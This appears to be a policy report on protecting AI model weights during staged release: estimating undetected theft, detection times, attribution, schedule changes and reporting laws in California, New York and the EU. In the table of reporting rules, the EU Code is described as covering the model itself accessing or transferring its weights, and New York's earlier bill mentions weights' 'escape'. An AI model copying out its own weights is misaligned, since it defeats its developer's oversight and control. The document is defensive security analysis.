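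Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. Developers could release models more openly as they demonstrate more safety. AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value, developers could limit downloads to credentialed researchers, much as the medical database UK Biobank limits access to its data. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

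Limited downloads are the weak part of this proposal because each researcher with a copy is another place the weights could leak from. If 100 researchers each had a 1% chance a month of losing or sharing the file, the first leak would come after about a month on average, or about ten months if the chance were 0.1%. The developer should use this tier only for models whose weights it could tolerate becoming public, and use sandboxes for the rest.

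A developer that publishes a family of models by size can also train the largest model only after the stages for the smaller ones have ended, so that there is nothing larger to steal in the meantime. Training in sequence would take longer, and partners could not study the largest model during the early stages.

### Signs of a bad design

Strict vetting of users combined with loose access for vendors is the easiest warning sign to miss, because companies publish only the vetting. A planner can check for it by listing everyone who could log in to the model or read its weights on a given day, including contractors and cloud staff, and counting how many went through the same checks as the vetted users.

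Another warning sign is a security assessment scheduled after the first stage opens. In a release with the Mythos dates, an assessment two weeks into the schedule would come 56 days after the weights first existed. Passing it would show that the systems were secure that day, but not whether somebody had already copied the weights.

Copies without a deletion date can also add avoidable theft risk. If a partner finishes its work in the first month of a six-month schedule, its copy adds to the theft rate for the other five months unless the developer makes it delete the file. Announcing a dangerous ability in detail before the security work is finished also adds risk, because it attracts thieves when the weights are easiest to take.

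## Deciding what to do when a theft is suspected

Someone can steal a developer's weights without the developer knowing. Planning a response therefore starts before any alarm, with an estimate of the probability that someone has already stolen a copy.

### The chance that a copy is gone without an alarm

Suppose 1,000 developers each hold the weights of a new model for six months, at an assumed theft rate of 0.1 a month. About 451 of them have their weights stolen. If developers notice half of all thefts, 225 find out and 226 don't. Together with the 549 whose weights were not stolen, that makes 775 developers who have detected no theft, and 29% of them have had their weights stolen.

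In general, F is the chance of a theft so far, and d is the chance that the developer would have noticed it by now. The chance of a theft despite the silence is:

**(1 − d)F / (1 − dF)**

The numerator is the chance of an unnoticed theft, and the denominator is the total chance of hearing no alarm, whether or not a theft has occurred. The table shows the result after six months.

| Assumed theft rate per month | Chance of a theft (F) | Chance after silence, d = 0.2 | Chance after silence, d = 0.5 | Chance after silence, d = 0.9 |
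|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 94% | 91% | 66% |

If a developer is poor at detecting theft, a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that its weights have not been stolen. For example, if the theft rate is 0.1 per month and the probability of detecting a theft, d, is 0.2, six months without an alert only lower the estimated probability of theft from 45% to 40%. A developer can get a rough value for d by hiring outside teams to try to copy the weights, without warning its security staff, and counting how often the staff notice. That value applies to attackers about as skilled as those teams, so it is probably too high for a state attacker.

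### How long detection takes

The best available figures on detection come from ordinary intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security company Mandiant in 2025. The median time between a break-in and its detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network devices that security software can't monitor, stayed for nearly 400 days.

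A planner can turn a median detection time into a chance of an unnoticed theft. Assume that a developer is equally likely to notice a past theft on any day, and let k be 0.69 divided by the median detection time in months. The chance that a thief has taken the weights in the first T months and nobody has noticed is:

**h / (k − h) × (e^(−hT) − e^(−kT))**

Dividing this by itself plus e^(−hT), the chance of no theft, gives the chance that the weights have been stolen even though the developer has noticed nothing. At h = 0.1 over six months, a developer with a median detection time of 14 days would have noticed 91% of thefts, and the chance of an unnoticed theft is 7%. With a median of 122 days, it would have noticed 40%, and the chance is 33%. Over the 105 days between the first internal use of the Mythos-class models and their public release, the slower developer would have noticed 26% of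 thefts. A shorter schedule lowers the chance of a theft before release, but it also lowers the share of thefts the developer notices by then.

Weight theft could be harder to notice than these figures suggest. Mandiant's medians leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Ransomware groups have to reveal themselves to demand payment, but someone who has copied a file can leave and never return. In 2025, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. The rest presumably heard from outsiders, who may not know about a quiet theft.

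Weight theft could also be easier to detect. Mandiant measures detection time from the break-in, and an intruder may need weeks after that to reach the weights. A developer that keeps its few copies on closely watched systems might catch the intruder before the copying starts. Nobody has published detection times for weight theft, so a planner should probably assume 122 days for theft by states and insiders, and treat that figure as optimistic.

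Kutscher also warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If a release followed the Mythos dates, a developer with that policy would have deleted the logs from the weights' first 15 days by public release. Logs from every system that holds the weights should cover the entire life of the model.

### Establishing what the thief took

When something suspicious turns up, the developer should first find out whether the intruder got access to the model, an older version of it, or the full current weights.

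If the intruder only used the model, as the group that reached Mythos Preview did, the developer can close the account and usually keep its release schedule. It should still check whether the same login could have opened the weights file and whether the intruder collected enough answers to train another model.

If the thief has an older version of the model, the developer should test that version for the dangerous ability that led it to delay release. Testers should first remove the version's refusals and train it some more, as a thief would. If it still can't do the dangerous task, the developer should keep to the release schedule. If it can, the developer should respond as if the finished model had been stolen.

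The volume of outgoing data is useful evidence of whether an intruder copied the full weights. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. An intruder who sent out 20 gigabytes a day to avoid attention would need 70 days to copy it. If the logs show that the intruder had only 30 days, they have less than half of the file and probably can't run the model. Compression would shorten the copying time, so investigators should base this estimate on the smallest size at which the model still works well.

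Sometimes the logs won't show how much of the weights file an intruder copied, if any. If the intruder could have read the whole file and the records are missing, the developer should plan as though all of it was stolen.

### Judging who has the copy

The thief's identity affects how soon a stolen copy of the weights becomes dangerous and how likely it is to spread. A state has more reason to keep the copy secret than a criminal or an angry employee does.

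Investigators may be unable to tell quickly whether a criminal group or a state is behind a theft, because the people who break in are not always the people who end up with the weights. Kutscher reports that in 2022 a group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to another group. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds. Tools or methods linked to a criminal group therefore don't rule out a state as the customer.

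A planner who can't identify the thief should prepare for whichever plausible thief would most undermine the purpose of the release stage. The route of the suspected theft is also a clue to who the thief is. Copies held by partners have leaked to the public before, while an intrusion into the developer's own training systems looks more like espionage.

### Changing the schedule after a secret theft

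The developer should count the time a thief has had to get the model running from the earliest date the thief could have finished copying the weights, not from the alarm. Suppose the alarm comes on day 30 of a 63-day schedule, and the logs show that an intruder could have finished copying the weights on day −10. A state that needs 14 days to get the model running could have been using it since day 4. A criminal group that needs 56 days won't have it running before day 46, so defenders still have 16 days against that group.

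The developer should use those 16 days to help the defenders whom the likely thief would attack first. A state might first attack telephone networks, power companies and government agencies, while a criminal group is more likely to start with hospitals and banks. The developer can give these defenders hosted access immediately and complete less urgent vetting afterwards. It can also send engineers to help them use the model.

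The developer should also tell maintainers about any flaws it has held back, such as the confirmed flaws that Anthropic had yet to report in May. After a theft, maintainers need the worst ones immediately, in order of danger, with proposed patches where possible. The developer should not publish the details, because most attackers still don't have the model and would learn about the flaws from the publication.

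The developer can keep delaying public release as long as the attackers this keeps out would do more harm with the model than ordinary defenders would prevent with it. If the thief later sells the copy to several criminal groups, the developer has to compare the two again.

### After somebody publishes a copy

A file on a download site that is presented as the stolen weights may be fake, or may be a weaker model under a false name. The developer should compare it with the real weights, which can be done in a few hours, before changing anything. If the file is genuine, restricting who may use the model for defence no longer serves much purpose. The developer should then open defensive access to anyone with a plausible need, and allow tasks that its safeguards usually block, such as analysing the commands in an attacker's log.

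Some limits on the developer's own service remain useful for a short while after the stolen weights appear, because most hobbyists don't have the chips to run a very large model, and an unrestricted account would give them the same abilities with no effort. These limits stop being useful once other companies host the copy or somebody shares a smaller version. The developer can check for either each week, and drop the remaining limits on hacking tasks when an attacker could get the same help elsewhere just as easily.

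### What a false alarm costs

Most of these steps are cheap if there was no theft, and the developer can reverse several of them.

| Step | Cost if nobody took the weights | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop adding accounts and copies during the investigation | Defenders wait, perhaps for several days | Yes |
| Send maintainers the unreported flaws | A larger backlog for volunteers | No, but they needed the reports anyway |
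| Give exposed defenders hosted access early | More accounts to watch, with less vetting | Yes |
| Keep the public stage closed | Nothing beyond the original plan | Yes |
| Open the model to the public early | Attackers get help they didn't have | Only partly; users keep what they learned |

The developer can take the first four steps on a modest suspicion, but opening the model early requires stronger evidence. In the earlier example where states would do most of the harm, a month of staging gains 2 units if nobody has a copy and loses 2.8 if a top state has one. In that example, opening early is better only if the chance of a state theft is above about 42%.

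A developer whose estimate is 29% would not reach that level through silence alone. Suppose its staff then find an unexplained data transfer that is three times as likely after a theft as without one. The odds rise from 0.41 to 1.23, a 55% chance of theft, so opening the model would be better on average. If harm is spread widely, however, staging still gains 0.8 units a month even when a state certainly has a copy, so the developer can wait for better evidence.

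### Whom the developer must tell, and when

California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, and the EU has a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. They treat a theft of weights very differently.

| Rule | When weight theft counts | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
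| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | When an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accesses or transfers the weights from secure storage | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

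*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. If a foreign state copies such a model and uses it without causing death or injury, this clause does not require the developer to report the theft to California.

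The law's other triggers don't close the gap. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A ransomware campaign that used stolen weights, cost companies $100 million and hurt nobody would fall outside both clauses. The law's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to those that already count as critical safety incidents.

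New York's original definition of a safety incident was wider than California's. Under the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that wording with California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

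New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California and has the same 24-hour rule. The deadline runs from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait to finish investigating before it reports. The insurance publisher IRMI lists civil penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one.

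Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A developer that found good evidence of a theft and then told the public its weights were safe might break this rule, even though it had no duty to report the theft.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to covering a silent theft. It lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the duty to report extends to cases where the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. It is less clear whether the definition covers a partner who passes on a copy it was allowed to have, which is probably how LLaMA leaked.

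The first report must give the approximate dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, what the developer has done, and what it thinks the authorities should do. The developer must note anything it doesn't know yet, update the report at least every four weeks, and file a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the stolen model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the first report is due within two days. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

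In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code say they assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

The legal deadlines are a minimum, and none of these rules requires the developer to warn the organisations that a thief is likely to attack. The developer should first tell the partners and cloud providers that hold copies, because the weights may have been stolen through one of them, and the national security agencies, which may know who is responsible. It should do this by phone or in person, since an intruder may be reading its email. It should warn the likely targets next. A public announcement can wait until the developer has closed the route the thief used, because it would also show other thieves that the attack worked.

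### The stolen-weights scenario

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three hypothetical AI emergencies, one of which begins with stolen weights. They reasoned through the scenarios themselves rather than running an exercise with officials, so the gaps they identified are their own judgements.

In the theft scenario, a leading US company has a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and it pauses further work for at least a few months to build safeguards. Intelligence agencies find signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning an attack. The company limits who can read the weights, runs an insider-threat programme and occasionally hires outside teams to test its security. A foreign state steals the weights anyway, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build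 stronger ones without the safeguards.

The weights stay exposed throughout the pause, as they do during a staged release. Wasil and colleagues concluded that the government has few options after weights are stolen, because nobody can "unrelease" them and containing them may require the cooperation of everyone who has a copy. They therefore focus mostly on prevention. The government could lock down the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker, disrupt the attacker's operations before the theft, or move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory.

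They also found problems at each step of a response. A company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test did not have to tell the government. An official who heard about it might not know whom to alert, and a senior official might not see why it mattered. There were few plans for what to do next. They recommended regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline with trained people, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, written plans with contact details, and regular drills. They also wanted the US to announce that it would treat attempted weight theft as a national security threat.

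The reporting duties in the study came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. State law has replaced some of them, and California's act requires a channel for developers and the public to report incidents. The outside evaluators at Anthropic resemble the proposed inspectors but do not work for the government.

The federal government's June order on Fable 5 showed that it can act quickly, but the order would have had no effect on a stolen copy running on the thief's computers. Detection seems to have improved less, since in September 2026 Khanna still had to ask the companies how many attempts to steal their weights they knew of. Developers can run the drills that Wasil and colleagues recommended without waiting for Congress. A useful drill would start with an ambiguous log entry on a Friday evening and measure how long the company takes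 to decide what the intruder could have copied and whom to call.
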